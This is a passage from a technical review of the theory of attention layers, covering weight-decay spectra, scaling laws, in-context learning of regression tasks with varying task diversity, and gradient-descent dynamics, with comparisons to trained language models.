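In the main simulations, sequences have two tokens, r⋆ = 0.5 d and λ = 0.01. The noise variance is one sixth of the variance of the teacher's scores. Half of the teacher's eigenvalues are zero and the rest lie between 0.12 and 4.12, as in the earlier example of this width. The researchers trained the student with Adam at d = 200 for n/d² = 0.05, 0.5, 4 and 40, with 64 runs, and compared the singular values of W with the formula.

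With the least data, most eigenvalues of S are exactly zero. The student has only 0.1 d² usable equations for the d²/2 distinct entries of S, and the penalty makes it fit them with a low-rank matrix. As n grows, δ falls, and the teacher's largest eigenvalues first stretch the upper edge of the noise and then stand out from it.

With the most data, the spectrum splits into two bulks, one close to the teacher's nonzero eigenvalues and the other close to zero. They separate once the noise is small compared with 0.12. The lower bulk is the teacher's zero eigenvalues, spread to both sides of zero by the noise. The shift ε is much smaller than δ in this case, so step 3 removes only about half of these eigenvalues. The trained layer therefore has a rank of about 0.75 d, compared with the teacher's 0.5 d, and many of its nonzero eigenvalues are very small. The measured singular values agreed with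 the theory throughout, including the fraction at zero.

The test error at λ = 0.01 falls steadily with n. With weaker weight decay, it peaks at the interpolation threshold, the largest n at which the student can fit every training label. If the labels contained only noise, a wide student with two tokens could fit n = d²/8 sequences. This is half the number that counting the entries of S would give, because S cannot have negative eigenvalues. The threshold is higher when the student can partly match the teacher.

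### Training the product or the matrix

One could also train the entries of S directly, with a squared penalty. Such a student can represent more functions, because its S may have negative eigenvalues. But in a comparison at d = 100 with r⋆ = 0.05 d (five directions), weak label noise and the best λ for each method, training W gave a much lower test error at every n.

In the theory, the directly trained student also ends up with S⋆ + δZ, but the squared penalty only multiplies this matrix by a constant, so all the noise eigenvalues remain. The nuclear norm removes most of them. Part of the advantage comes from not allowing negative eigenvalues, and the comparison does not separate this from the effect of the penalty.

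Without label noise, one can compare the amounts of data that each student needs to recover the teacher exactly. Evaluating the formulas for two tokens and vanishing λ gives:

| Teacher width r⋆ | Bayes-optimal, n/d² | Training W, n/d² | Training S directly, n/d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 d | 0.024 | 0.046 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 d | 0.188 | 0.211 | 0.25 |

The direct student always needs as many equations as S has distinct entries, which requires order d² sequences. For very narrow teachers, the student that trains W needs three times as many sequences as the Bayes-optimal one, but that number is still of order d·r⋆. The ratio of the direct student's requirement to that of the student that trains W therefore grows like d/r⋆.

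### Where the error comes from

If the teacher's eigenvalues s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … decrease quickly, one can split the test error into parts that correspond to parts of the spectrum. The noise δZ alone has eigenvalues between −2δ and 2δ. By a standard result of random matrix theory, a teacher eigenvalue s larger than δ produces a separate outlier at s + δ²/s, whereas a smaller one disappears in the noise. Let K be the number of eigenvalues above δ. The test error is a constant, which remains however large n becomes, plus an excess with four terms. For weak weight decay (ε < 2δ) they are:

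- **Overfitting** is the mean square of the noise eigenvalues that remain after the shift by ε.
- **Underfitting** is (s²_{K+1} + … + s_d²)/d, the part of the teacher that the student has not learned.
- **Approximation error** is the error in the K outliers. Each has the wrong size, by δ²/s − ε, and its direction differs slightly from the teacher's.
- **Mismatch** is the difference between the mean squared eigenvalue of the teacher and that of the student before the final rescaling. It matters when the student settles on a scale η that does not minimise the test error.

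For an outlier, the approximation error is [(δ²/s − ε)² + 2(δ²/s)(s + δ²/s − ε)]/d. The published formula lacks the factor 2, but this omission does not change how the error scales with n.

Mismatch arises mainly below the interpolation threshold, where a student with very weak weight decay reproduces the noisy labels exactly and its scores end up on the same scale as the teacher's. A student with a smaller η would predict new labels better, because averaging the softmax over noisy scores gives a flatter distribution than the softmax of the scores without noise.

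Stronger weight decay reduces overfitting but can increase the approximation error, because it also shrinks the outliers. The best weight decay strength λ is roughly the smallest value that removes the noise bulk. Separating the error into these two parts assumes that S is already well aligned with S⋆, so the separation is only qualitative when the error is large.

### Learning one mode after another

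Suppose now that the teacher's eigenvalues follow a power law,

s_i = √d · i^(−γ), with γ > 1/2

Each eigenvalue with its direction is a mode. When weight decay is weak, δ² is proportional to d²/n, and the student learns mode i once s_i exceeds δ, that is when

n > C · d · i^(2γ)

for some constant C. For γ = 0.75, the tenth mode needs about 32 times as many sequences as the first. Each mode has its own threshold, but their sum gives a smooth learning curve. The number of learned modes is K ∝ (n/d)^(1/(2γ)), and the modes that the student has not learned contribute

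(1/d) Σ_{i>K} d · i^(−2γ) ∝ K^(1−2γ) ∝ (n/d)^(−(1 − 1/(2γ)))

At γ = 0.75 the exponent is 1/3, so the excess error halves when the number of sequences grows eightfold.

Under strong weight decay, the shift ε is larger than the noise and takes over as the cutoff. It is proportional to λd²/n, so K ∝ (n/(λd^(3/2)))^(1/γ). The same sum now gives the exponent 2 − 1/γ, or 2/3 at γ = 0.75. The complete list of regimes is:

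| Training sequences and weight decay | Excess error, up to constants | Decay at γ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| d ≪ n ≪ d², λ ≪ √n/d | (d/n)^(1−1/(2γ)) + (n/d²)^(2/5) | n^(−1/3), then a rise |
| n ≫ d², λ ≪ √n/d | d²/n | n^(−1) |
| λ ≫ √n/d, n/d^(γ+3/2) ≪ λ ≪ n/d^(3/2) | (λd^(3/2)/n)^(2−1/γ) | n^(−2/3) |
| √n/d ≪ λ ≪ n/d^(γ+3/2) | (λd²/n)² | n^(−2) |

The attention paper gives the upper limit on λ in the third row as n/d, but no mode exceeds the cutoff unless n is larger than λd^(3/2). *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the limit as n/d^(3/2) and finds the same exponents for networks with quadratic hidden units.

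Strong weight decay gives the larger exponent, but its error starts higher, so it is not necessarily better. The two laws meet at λ ≈ √n/d. Defilippis and colleagues found that, up to logarithms, this is also the best λ over a wide range of n, and that it achieves the Bayes-optimal rate. With much weaker weight decay, the student starts to fit noise before n reaches order d². For γ = 0.75, the second term in the first row exceeds the first once n passes about d^1.55. The error then rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold before falling again.

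Simulations with γ = 0.75 and d = 200 followed the predicted curves for λ = 1/d, 1 and √d. Given the limits in the table, the power laws with exponents 1/3 and 2/3 each hold only while n grows by a factor of about 14 to 53. That range is too short to measure an exponent precisely from simulations alone.

The formula for S assumes that n/d² and λ stay fixed as d grows. The scaling laws rest on the additional conjecture that it still holds when n is much smaller or larger than d² and λ changes with d. Mathematicians have proved the corresponding result for kernel ridge regression, but only simulations support the conjecture for attention.

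### Width as a second form of regularisation

The theory above requires r to be at least the rank the student would reach if its width were unlimited. Girardin, Troiani and colleagues (2026), in *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks*, removed this restriction for quadratic networks. Their formula for the learned matrix adds a step that keeps only the r largest eigenvalues. A narrow student then learns the r strongest modes, and its excess error falls as r^(1−2γ). At γ = 0.75, halving this excess error takes four times the width.

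Once the width r exceeds roughly (n/d)^(1/(2γ)), the student can also fit directions that are mostly noise, and with weak weight decay, extra width can increase the error. Choosing the best width achieves the Bayes-optimal rate, as does choosing the best λ. Girardin and colleagues expect the same for attention heads. A proof is harder than for wide students because limiting the rank makes the problem non-convex, even for quadratic networks.

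### What trained transformers show

The singular values of a large random matrix follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which has sharp upper and lower edges, so values outside those edges indicate what training has changed. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compares this law with the weights of three language models: BERT, Pythia with 410 million parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. In all three, the query matrices had larger outliers than the matrices that project the attention output, which stayed close to the law. The key and value matrices also had outliers in the blocks of Pythia and Llama that the paper examines more closely. The outlying directions aligned with principal axes of the layer's inputs, which supports the theory's interpretation of outliers as learned features. In Pythia, the outliers of the value matrix grew during training, and blocks near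 the output had more of them than blocks near the input.

The agreement with the theory is only qualitative. In the theory, the bulk comes from finite data and label noise, since the lowest minimum does not depend on the initial weights, but in a language model much of it could be left over from the random initialisation. Small singular values are also not always noise. Staats and colleagues found that removing them after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) made the models clearly worse. The boundary between bulk and outliers is also approximate, according to *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026), because trained weights are not Gaussian and their spectra can have heavy tails.

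Kobayashi and colleagues tested the nuclear-norm bias more directly by training language models with 125 million parameters and varying the weight decay on the attention layers. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. The rank of the query-key product fell as weight decay increased, and the common setting of 0.1 already reduced it noticeably. They also found that in Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, the penalty on the two factors almost equals the nuclear norm of the product.

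A newer experiment limits this result. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models of the OLMo-2 type. At the default weight decay of 0.1, the query-key products had nearly full rank, though full rank for one head is already far below the token dimension. A weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of these products, but the product of the value and output matrices stayed close to full rank. The theory cannot predict the rank from the weight decay setting, because its λ multiplies a penalty added to a loss over the whole training set, whereas language-model optimisers shrink the weights directly at every step.

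Lower rank brought only small gains in Kobayashi and colleagues' models. Perplexity, a measure of error in predicting new text, fell from 11.72 to 11.67 when the weight decay of the attention layers increased from 0 to 0.1 and that of the other layers stayed at 0.1. With the attention layers' weight decay at 0.25, perplexity was 11.70. Each value was uncertain by about 0.02 to 0.03. Han and colleagues found a clearer benefit after fine-tuning, when models trained with more than the default weight decay performed better. They suggest that low rank may prevent the attention layers from fitting noise, but stronger weight decay also changed the models' internal representations, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rank.

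## When does linear attention learn to solve new tasks in context?

In most of the models so far, one teacher labels every sequence, and the student stores what it learns about that teacher in its weights. In-context learning instead requires a model to learn the task from examples in its input. A language model does this when it translates a word correctly after seeing a few English words with their Italian translations. The simplest solvable version is linear regression.

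### A regression inside each sequence

Each sequence contains L worked examples and a query. The examples are pairs of an input x_i and a label

y_i = w·x_i + noise

The entries of x_i are independent Gaussian numbers of variance 1/d, and the noise has variance σ². The task vector w has d standard Gaussian entries. It is fixed within each sequence but varies between sequences, drawn from a fixed pool of M training tasks. The student has to predict the label of the query x_q. Because w varies between sequences, knowing one task vector helps little, and the student has to learn how to estimate w from the examples.

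*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, which the first section mentioned, solves this problem for a single layer. Lu and colleagues make each example a token with d + 1 entries, x_i followed by y_i. The query token has a zero in place of its label. The layer's prediction is then

ŷ = (d/L) Σ_i (x_q·Γ·x_i) y_i

where the d × d matrix Γ combines the query, key and value weights. The layer scores each example against the query and uses the scores to average the labels. Lu and colleagues drop some weights that symmetry makes useless. They keep d others, which multiply the average squared label and have no effect in the limit.

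Moving the sum inside gives

ŷ = x_q·Γ·b,  with  b = (d/L) Σ_i y_i x_i

The vector b is a noisy estimate of w, with average w and an error of variance q = (1 + σ²)d/L in each entry. The prediction is linear in Γ because it is the sum of the entries of Γ, each multiplied by the matching entry of x_q bᵀ. Training on n sequences with a squared loss and a squared penalty on Γ is therefore ridge regression with n examples and d² unknowns.

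Random matrix theory gives the error when L/d, M/d and n/d² stay fixed as d grows. A sequence needs about d examples to determine the d entries of w, and the student needs about d tasks to learn how task vectors are distributed. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations at d = 100 agreed with the formulas.

### The best a linear layer can do

With unlimited sequences and tasks, the optimal Γ is the identity matrix divided by 1 + q. The layer takes b as its estimate of w and shrinks it to allow for the noise. Its error is

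σ² + q/(1 + q)

For L = 2d and σ² = 0.01, this error is 0.35, compared with 1.01 for a layer that always predicts zero. The Bayes-optimal method, ridge regression on the examples in the sequence, has an error of 0.02. It corrects for accidental correlations among the L inputs by inverting a matrix that differs from one sequence to the next. The linear layer multiplies b by the same Γ for every sequence, so it can't make this correction and needs about 100d examples to reach an error of 0.02.

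### Too few training sequences

If L/d and M/d are both very large, the error on new tasks becomes that of ordinary regression with d² unknowns. Without weight decay it is

1 − α + σ²/(1 − α) for α < 1,  and  σ²α/(α − 1) for α > 1

where α = n/d². With σ² = 0.01, the values are:

| n/d² | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.02 |

This is double descent, as in the random transformer of Demir and Doğan, and weight decay again flattens the peak. At n = d² the layer has just enough weights to fit every training label, including the noise, and this makes some weights very large.

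Longer sequences can also make the error worse. Suppose n is larger than d² but the pool has fewer than d tasks. In the d − M directions that no training task uses, b contains only noise, which shrinks as L grows. A layer without weight decay fits label noise with these tiny inputs, so it needs large weights. A new task has a real signal in those directions, and the large weights amplify it. The error this adds is approximately

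(1 − M/d) · σ²/(1 + σ²) · Ld/(n − d²)

For M = d/2, n = 2d², L = 100d and σ² = 0.01, it is about 0.5. Any positive weight decay keeps the error from growing indefinitely with L.

This applies when the training and test sequences both get longer. If only the test sequences get longer, the error always falls, as Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) found in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*. The weights are then fixed, so a longer sequence only reduces the noise in b.

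### From memorising to solving new tasks

To separate memorising from in-context learning, Lu and colleagues compare the error on tasks from the training pool with the error on freshly drawn tasks. With unlimited sequences, the layer learns

Γ = R (R + qI)⁻¹,  with  R = (1/M) Σ_j w_j w_jᵀ

where w₁, …, w_M are the training tasks. All that the layer retains about these tasks is the matrix R. If M is less than d, R is zero in d − M directions, and the layer ignores whatever part of a new task lies there. Evaluating the formulas for L = 10d without label noise gives:

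| Tasks in the pool, M/d | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.548 |
| 1 | 0.073 | 0.218 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.108 |
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.092 |

When the pool of training tasks is small, the layer gains accuracy on those tasks by discarding noise outside their span. As the pool grows, the layer loses this advantage, but its error on new tasks falls by a factor of six.

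The change is gradual at any fixed L/d. It becomes a sharp transition at M = d if L/d and n/d² both go to infinity with Ld/n fixed. The gap between the two errors is then

(1 − M/d) · [ 1 + (σ²/(1 + σ²)) · Ld/n ]

for M < d, and zero above. The first factor is the share of a new task vector that lies outside the span of the training tasks. Lu and colleagues print the inverse of Ld/n in this formula, but their own general result gives the ratio shown here, as does the later formula of Letey and colleagues.

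At finite L/d the gap shrinks as d/M for large M. For comparison, Lu and colleagues consider a pure memoriser, a Bayesian estimator whose prior contains only the training tasks. It is optimal on the training pool, but its gap closes only when M is exponentially large in d, since a new task is otherwise far from every stored one. The linear layer cannot memorise tasks this way because it stores only a d × d matrix.

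Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, studied the same kind of layer during training. The loss is quadratic in Γ, so they could solve gradient descent with very small steps exactly at finite d. The test loss rose during training when there were few tasks and fell when there were many. Each sequence has its own task, so adding tasks also adds sequences, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of task diversity.

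### Training tasks that differ from test tasks

Letey and colleagues let the training tasks have covariance matrix C_train and the test tasks C_test. Some directions of w are then more common than others. The error on new tasks splits into two parts, and only one of them depends on how the directions of C_test line up with those of C_train. With unlimited sequences and tasks, and if both matrices have the same eigenvectors, this misalignment part is

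(1/d) Σ_i t_i · ( q/(c_i + q) )²

where c_i and t_i are the training and test variances in direction i. At q = 0.1, the layer misses 0.2% of the signal in a direction with c_i = 2, 25% in one with c_i = 0.1, and all of it in a direction that never occurs in training.

More training tasks do not always help. In simulations at d = 120, the error fell as M grew when training and test tasks had the same distribution, but it could rise for test tasks along directions that were rare in training. One cause, visible in the formulas, is that a layer trained on more tasks lets through more directions of b, along with their noise. The added noise brings no benefit if the test signal lies in a direction the layer still suppresses.

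Training on the test distribution is not always best. Letey and colleagues gave the training and test covariance matrices eigenvalues that fall as a power law. For small M/d, the error was lower when the training spectrum was steeper than the test spectrum. A steeper spectrum concentrates the few tasks on the most important directions. Making the spectrum too steep increased the error, and the benefit weakened as M grew.

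The transition from memorising to solving new tasks moves to M = rank(C_train), regardless of the test distribution. This fits the span argument, because that many random tasks are enough to span every direction that can occur. Simulations at d = 80 with a half-rank C_train followed the predicted curves, with the transition at M = d/2.

### Nonlinear tasks: kernel and feature learners

In *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that when the label is a nonlinear function f(w·x), linear attention learns only the linear part of f, and the rest acts as additional label noise. For f(z) = sin z, the label has variance 0.432, of which the linear part accounts for 0.368. No amount of data can reduce the error below the remaining 0.064. If f has no linear part, as when f is even, the layer does no better than always predicting zero,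 regardless of sequence length or the number of tasks. The derivation is heuristic, but simulations at d = 64 and d = 32 supported it.

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares adding a nonlinear layer before the attention with adding one after it. The kernel learner converts each input into D fixed nonlinear features and then applies linear attention, which has D² weights. The feature learner applies linear attention to the original inputs and passes the result through a trained function of one variable.

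In the main experiment, the target has a linear part with variance 0.75 and a quadratic part with variance 0.25. Each input has d = 32 entries, and the kernel uses all linear and quadratic features, so D = 559. The pool has 24 tasks, and each sequence has 1,024 examples.

| Training sequences n | Learner | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | Feature | 0.061 | 0.421 |
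| 36,864 | Kernel | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| 1,200,000 | Feature | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| 1,200,000 | Kernel | 0.037 | 0.657 |

The feature learner's error peaks near n = d², about 1,000 sequences, and the kernel learner's near n = D², about 312,000. Between the peaks, the feature learner is better on both kinds of task. With enough sequences, the kernel learner memorises better than the feature learner, but it still does badly on new tasks. The span argument suggests this is because 24 tasks cover very little of a 559-dimensional space.

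The kernel learner loses its advantage on the training tasks as the pool grows. For very long sequences and unlimited n, Gu and colleagues predict that the two learners' errors cross at M = 5d/3, which is 40 tasks at d = 24. In simulations, the crossing fell between 24 and 48 tasks.

The learners also need different sequence lengths. Let c_k² be the variance of the target's degree-k part and D_k the number of degree-k features, which is roughly d^k/k!. With unlimited sequences and tasks, no label noise, and equal training and test lengths, the errors are

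kernel: Σ_k c_k² D_k / (D_k + c_k² L)

feature: 1 − Σ_k c_k² r^k,  with  r = c₁²L / (d + c₁²L)

The kernel formula assumes that the features include every degree in the target. The kernel learner estimates each degree separately and needs L of order d² for the quadratic part. The feature learner estimates only the number w·x_q, up to scale, and r is the squared correlation between this estimate and the true value. Its trained function then recovers every degree at once. For the target above and L = 10d, the error at large d is 0.34 for the kernel learner and 0.14 for the feature learner. The feature learner requires c₁ to be nonzero, because the attention layer finds w through the linear part.

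The trained function is tuned to the noise at the training length, so testing on a longer sequence can increase the feature learner's error but always reduces the kernel learner's.

Gu and colleagues proved these length formulas. Their predictions at finite n and M rely on the replica method and an assumed Gaussian equivalence. The predicted errors agreed well with the simulations, but the measured order parameters deviated visibly from the predictions near the kernel learner's peak. Each point there comes from one training run, so the deviation could be due to random variation, the small dimension or a failure of the assumed equivalence.

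### Softmax and feed-forward layers

For trained transformers with softmax, the evidence comes only from simulations. Lu and colleagues trained four kinds of network on the linear task: linear attention with separate query, key and value matrices, softmax attention, and stacks of two and three blocks that combine softmax attention with an MLP. All showed double descent. They fitted the number of sequences n at the interpolation threshold to a power of d, and the exponents were 1.87 for linear attention, 1.66 for softmax attention, 2.13 for two blocks and 2.08 for three, compared with a predicted 2. This supports the scaling n ∝ d², though less clearly for softmax attention alone. It is a weak test of the rest of the theory, because the number of weights in each network is also proportional to d², which would suggest the same scaling by itself.

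Task diversity also has this effect in the two-block transformer. With L = d and n = 10d², the gap between new and training tasks fell towards zero as M/d grew, in a similar way at d = 20, 40 and 80. It was close to zero before M reached d. With the same L and unlimited sequences, the linear formulas still give a gap of about 0.28 at M = d, so the transformer needs fewer tasks to close the gap than the theory predicts.

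The theory's error levels do not carry over to the transformers in experiments by Raventós and colleagues (2023), which Lu and colleagues cite. Those transformers approached the error of ridge regression on the examples once the pool of training tasks was large enough. A single linear layer has a much higher error unless the sequences are very long.

Letey and colleagues tested their misalignment measure on a two-block softmax transformer with MLPs at d = 20. When they varied the test tasks, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured error rankings was 0.99. A simpler measure, the trace of C_test C_train⁻¹, reached 0.96, so the experiment is stronger evidence that alignment matters than that the full formula is needed. Centered kernel alignment, a general-purpose similarity measure, reached only 0.39.

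Task diversity may also determine whether in-context learning lasts. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesises, based on simulations, that a transformer keeps its general solution throughout training if the number of tasks exceeds a critical value. With fewer tasks, it can find the general solution and later replace it with a memorised one.

Double descent is the finding least likely to matter for language models. It requires a student that trains on a fixed set of sequences until it fits them all, but language models see most of their training text about once, so Lu and colleagues do not expect the peak to appear in them. The transition with task diversity does not depend on reusing sequences, because it remains in the formulas when n is unlimited and only the pool of tasks is finite.

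## Does gradient descent reach the solutions the theory describes?

The previous sections mostly describe the Bayes-optimal error and the error at the lowest point of the training loss. Practitioners get a third error, which is the error where gradient descent stops after starting from random weights. In attention models, gradient descent can stop at a minimum that is not the lowest, as it does in the positional-semantic model.

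The theories in this section describe the training process itself. The simplest case is one-pass SGD, which uses a new sequence at every step, so the number of steps equals the number of sequences.

### How a narrow layer leaves its starting point

Arnaboldi and colleagues analysed one-pass SGD for a tied attention layer of width 1. The label is a function g of the teacher's projections h₁, …, h_L of the L tokens, and the student's weight vector w has a fixed length. The expected loss depends on w only through its overlap with the teacher, θ = w·w⋆/d, and its L overlaps with the positional vectors, Pw/√d. For a random w, these overlaps are all of order 1/√d (about 0.03 at d = 1,000), and the loss is almost flat there.

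Without positional encodings, the expected loss for small θ is a constant minus a multiple of θᵏ. Here k is the sequence information exponent, the lowest degree at which the label has a nonzero correlation with a product of Hermite polynomials of the projections. The first four nonconstant Hermite polynomials are h, h² − 1, h³ − 3h and h⁴ − 6h² + 3. For example, the label h₁ + h₂ has k = 1, and h₁h₂ has k = 2.

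The slope that drives learning is proportional to θᵏ⁻¹. For k = 2, θ grows exponentially and needs a time τ of order log d to reach a fixed size. For k = 4, the slope starts at about d^(−3/2) and τ is of order d. Each gradient also contains noise in all d directions, which limits the step size to about 1/(dτ). SGD therefore needs about τ·dτ = dτ² steps:

| Exponent k | Time τ | Sequences needed | At d = 1,000, ignoring constants |
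|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | log d | d log² d | 48,000 |
| 3 | √d | d² | 1 million |
| 4 | d | d³ | 1 billion |

The derivation replaces SGD with a differential equation that keeps the average effect of the noise. It also assumes that θ starts with the favourable sign and that the student's Hermite expansion contains the required degree.

A tied layer without positional encodings gives the same output for w and −w, so its exponent k is at least 2, and for a softmax teacher it equals 2. SGD is then slower than message passing, which needs n of order d, by only logarithmic factors. The gap is much larger for k = 4. If the label is h⁴ − 6h² + 3, a very large label implies that h² is large, and by the weak recovery formula of the replica section this is enough for message passing to start learning with n of order d. Message passing can transform the label in any way, whereas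 one-pass SGD on a squared loss uses only the correlation between the label and functions of the student's projections.

### What longer sequences and positions change

Arnaboldi and colleagues measured the benefit of weight sharing by comparing two students. The tied student adds up the tokens' projections on one vector w and applies an activation function to the sum. The untied student has a separate vector for each position. For the target Σ_a (h_a² − 1), the tied student escapes L² times faster when each student uses the largest step size at which it still learns, whereas counting weights would suggest only a factor of L. One factor of L arises because all L tokens update the same vector in the same direction, and the other because the tied student can still learn with steps L times larger. Simulations at d = 1,000 confirmed the L² scaling.

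Weight sharing can also prevent learning. The target h₁² − h₂² changes sign when the two tokens swap places, but the tied student's output does not change. The output is therefore uncorrelated with the label for any w, and SGD never leaves its initialization. The untied student can learn this target.

Adding positional encodings to the student can only lower the exponent or leave it unchanged. For the target 4/3 + (h₁⁴ − 6h₁² + 3) + 2(h₂⁴ − 6h₂² + 3), they lower it from 4 to 2, so the escape takes about d log² d sequences instead of d³. But this faster escape does not mean that the student learns the teacher's weights sooner. While θ is zero, the student's projections are independent of the teacher's, and the expected loss is

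Var(y) + E[ (f − E[y])² ]

where y is the label and f the student's output. Moving towards the positional vectors can only reduce the second term, by bringing f closer to the average label. SGD may then settle in a positional minimum that does not exist without the encodings. Arnaboldi and colleagues count any sizeable overlap as an escape, including an overlap with the positional vectors.

### Full-width layers need infinitely many quantities

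The expected loss of a full-width layer depends on only a few traces, such as Tr(SS⋆)/d, so its lowest value is the solution of a small optimisation problem over the possible values of these traces. Xu and colleagues found that training depends on much more. For a single token, a linear activation and a tied student S = WWᵀ, small gradient steps on W give

dS/dt = 2(SS⋆ + S⋆S) − 4S²

The factors of S on the right appear because the gradient with respect to W is the gradient with respect to S multiplied by W. The rate of change of Tr(S) therefore depends on Tr(SS⋆) and Tr(S²). Their rates of change depend in turn on traces of products of three matrices, such as Tr(S²S⋆), and so on to ever longer products.

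No cleverer choice of variables can close it. If the teacher is S⋆ = cI, each eigenvalue λ of S evolves separately:

dλ/dt = 4λ(c − λ)

Small eigenvalues take longer to reach c than large ones, so the curve of the average eigenvalue over time depends on their whole initial distribution. Xu and colleagues proved that one cannot reproduce all such curves from any fixed finite set of numbers that varies continuously with this distribution.

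One can still calculate the dynamics accurately by setting all traces of more than p matrices to zero, because the error in the remaining traces shrinks exponentially as p grows. In simulations with two tokens, softmax and d = 400, the truncated equations approached the measured SGD curves as p increased. The proofs require sufficiently strong weight decay to keep the weights from growing without bound. In the simulations, the weights stayed bounded without weight decay.

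### Three ways to write the same matrix

Even with the same loss, training can differ depending on whether the student trains S directly, as WWᵀ, or as UVᵀ with separate query and key weights. The question here is whether SGD starts to learn at all in each case. An earlier section compared the final test error of the first two.

Take one token, with score z = (x·S·x − Tr S)/√d for the student and z⋆ for the teacher, and let an activation σ turn each score into an output. The squared loss pulls S towards S⋆ with a strength proportional to

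E[ σ′(z) σ′(z⋆) ]

If the two scores are independent, this is the product of the two average slopes. For σ(z) = z² − 1 the slope is 2z, which averages to zero, so there is no pull. A student that trains S directly from random mean-zero entries is in this situation. Xu and colleagues proved that if the pull vanishes at every state without overlap, such a student learns nothing about the teacher within order d² log d sequences.

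A tied student avoids this because WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, which makes t = Tr(S)/d positive. The student's score contains the term t(|x|² − d)/√d, which is large for tokens with large norm, and a tied teacher's score contains a similar term. The two scores are therefore correlated before training begins. If both have Gaussian weights of width r, the correlation is (r/d)/(1 + r/d), or 1/2 at r = d and 1/3 at r = d/2. For σ(z) = z² − 1, the pull is then positive. Because S multiplies the gradient, a pull towards S⋆ changes S by roughly 2tS⋆, which includes the teacher's directions as well as its trace.

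Xu and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on the loss, the tied student reaches a fixed overlap with S⋆ after order d² log d sequences. This overlap excludes the part that comes from the traces alone, so it shows that the student has learned something about S⋆ beyond its trace. The logarithm comes from the largest step size that the proof covers. By comparison, the Bayes-optimal student of a full-width layer starts to learn at any positive n/d². After the tied student reaches this first overlap, Xu and colleagues assume that the loss keeps falling at least in proportion to its remaining excess. Under that assumption, reaching the lowest loss takes about another d² log d sequences times the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

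With separate weights, S = UVᵀ, the trace can have either sign, and the student does not subtract it. The average score of a token with itself is then a quantity that training can change:

m = Tr(UVᵀ)/√d

A gradient step of size η changes U by a multiple of V and V by a multiple of U. Together these changes alter m by about η but the overlap with the teacher by only about η/d. Training therefore begins with a fast phase of order d log d sequences, in which m settles at the value that best fits the labels and the overlaps barely change. A slow phase of order d² log d sequences follows.

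Whether the student starts to learn the teacher in the slow phase depends on the average slopes of their activations after m has settled. For one token, learning starts if both the student's average slope, E[σ′(z)], and the teacher's, E[σ⋆′(z⋆)], are nonzero, where σ⋆ is the teacher's activation. The fast phase can change only the student's average slope, so it can't help if the teacher's is zero. Suppose the teacher is linear and the student's activation is (z² − 1)/√2 + (z³ − 3z)/√6, with scores of variance 1. The student's average slope is zero at m = 0, but the fast phase moves m to about −0.55, where the slope is about −0.41, and learning can start.

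| Student | What describes its training | When it escapes within order d² log d sequences |
|---|---|---|
| S, starting with zero trace | A few traces | If the pull is nonzero at the start |
| WWᵀ | An infinite hierarchy of traces | Under a mild condition on the loss |
| UVᵀ | An infinite hierarchy and the fast average m | If the pull is nonzero after the fast phase |

Simulations with one token supported this. At d = 400, the tied student learned with the linear, quadratic and cubic Hermite activations, while the student that trained S directly learned only with the linear one. At d = 800, the student with separate weights learned quickly with the linear activation, more slowly with the quadratic and slowest with the cubic. Xu and colleagues expect the learning time for such activations to depend on an information exponent, as it does for narrow layers, but leave the calculation to future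 work.

The paper's equations limit the comparison in two ways. First, whether the direct student stalls depends on its starting point. If S starts as a positive multiple of the identity and the teacher has a positive trace, the scores are correlated and the pull is nonzero for the quadratic activation too. The tied form guarantees this kind of start. Second, ordinary softmax lacks the symmetry that causes the stall. Raising a score raises its attention share, so the average slope is positive, and the condition for escape holds even when S starts with zero trace. The large differences between the three forms appear for activations whose average slope is zero, which the simulations used with a single token.

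### Averaging several runs

With a fixed training set, gradient descent can use each sequence many times. Boncoraglio and colleagues trained a full-width tied softmax layer this way, using Adam without weight decay on noiseless labels. They compared the error in S with the Bayes-optimal error over a range of n/d², for r = d/2 and 16 random problem instances.

Single runs had a higher error than the Bayes-optimal student. The researchers then trained the student several times on the same data from different random weights and averaged the resulting matrices:

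S_avg = (1/M) Σ_m W_m W_mᵀ / √(rd)

where M is the number of runs. The error of this average was compatible with the Bayes-optimal error. Both single runs and averages seemed to recover the teacher exactly from the optimal threshold onwards, although the loss is not convex and nothing in the theory guarantees that gradient descent finds the teacher there. Boncoraglio and colleagues call this behaviour well documented in such models but still not understood.

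Below the exact recovery threshold, many matrices fit all the noiseless labels, and without weight decay they all have zero training loss. The loss therefore doesn't determine which of them a run finds, and the choice depends on the random initialization. The result would make sense if the matrices found this way resembled random draws from the Bayes-optimal student's distribution P(S | data), because averaging many such draws gives the optimal estimate. By the Nishimori condition, a single draw would then have exactly twice the optimal squared error. But gradient descent is not designed to sample from this distribution, and no proof shows that it does so approximately.

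Maillard and colleagues had earlier used the same averaging for networks with quadratic hidden units. They drew the students' initial weights from the same distribution as the teacher's, which gives gradient descent some of the knowledge that the Bayes-optimal student has. Weight decay moved the error of single runs further from the optimum, though it can help when labels are noisy, as an earlier section explained.

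Averaging requires extra training, and its result generally doesn't fit into a layer of width r. Each run gives a matrix of rank at most r, but the average of several such matrices generally has a higher rank.

### Learning to compose permutations

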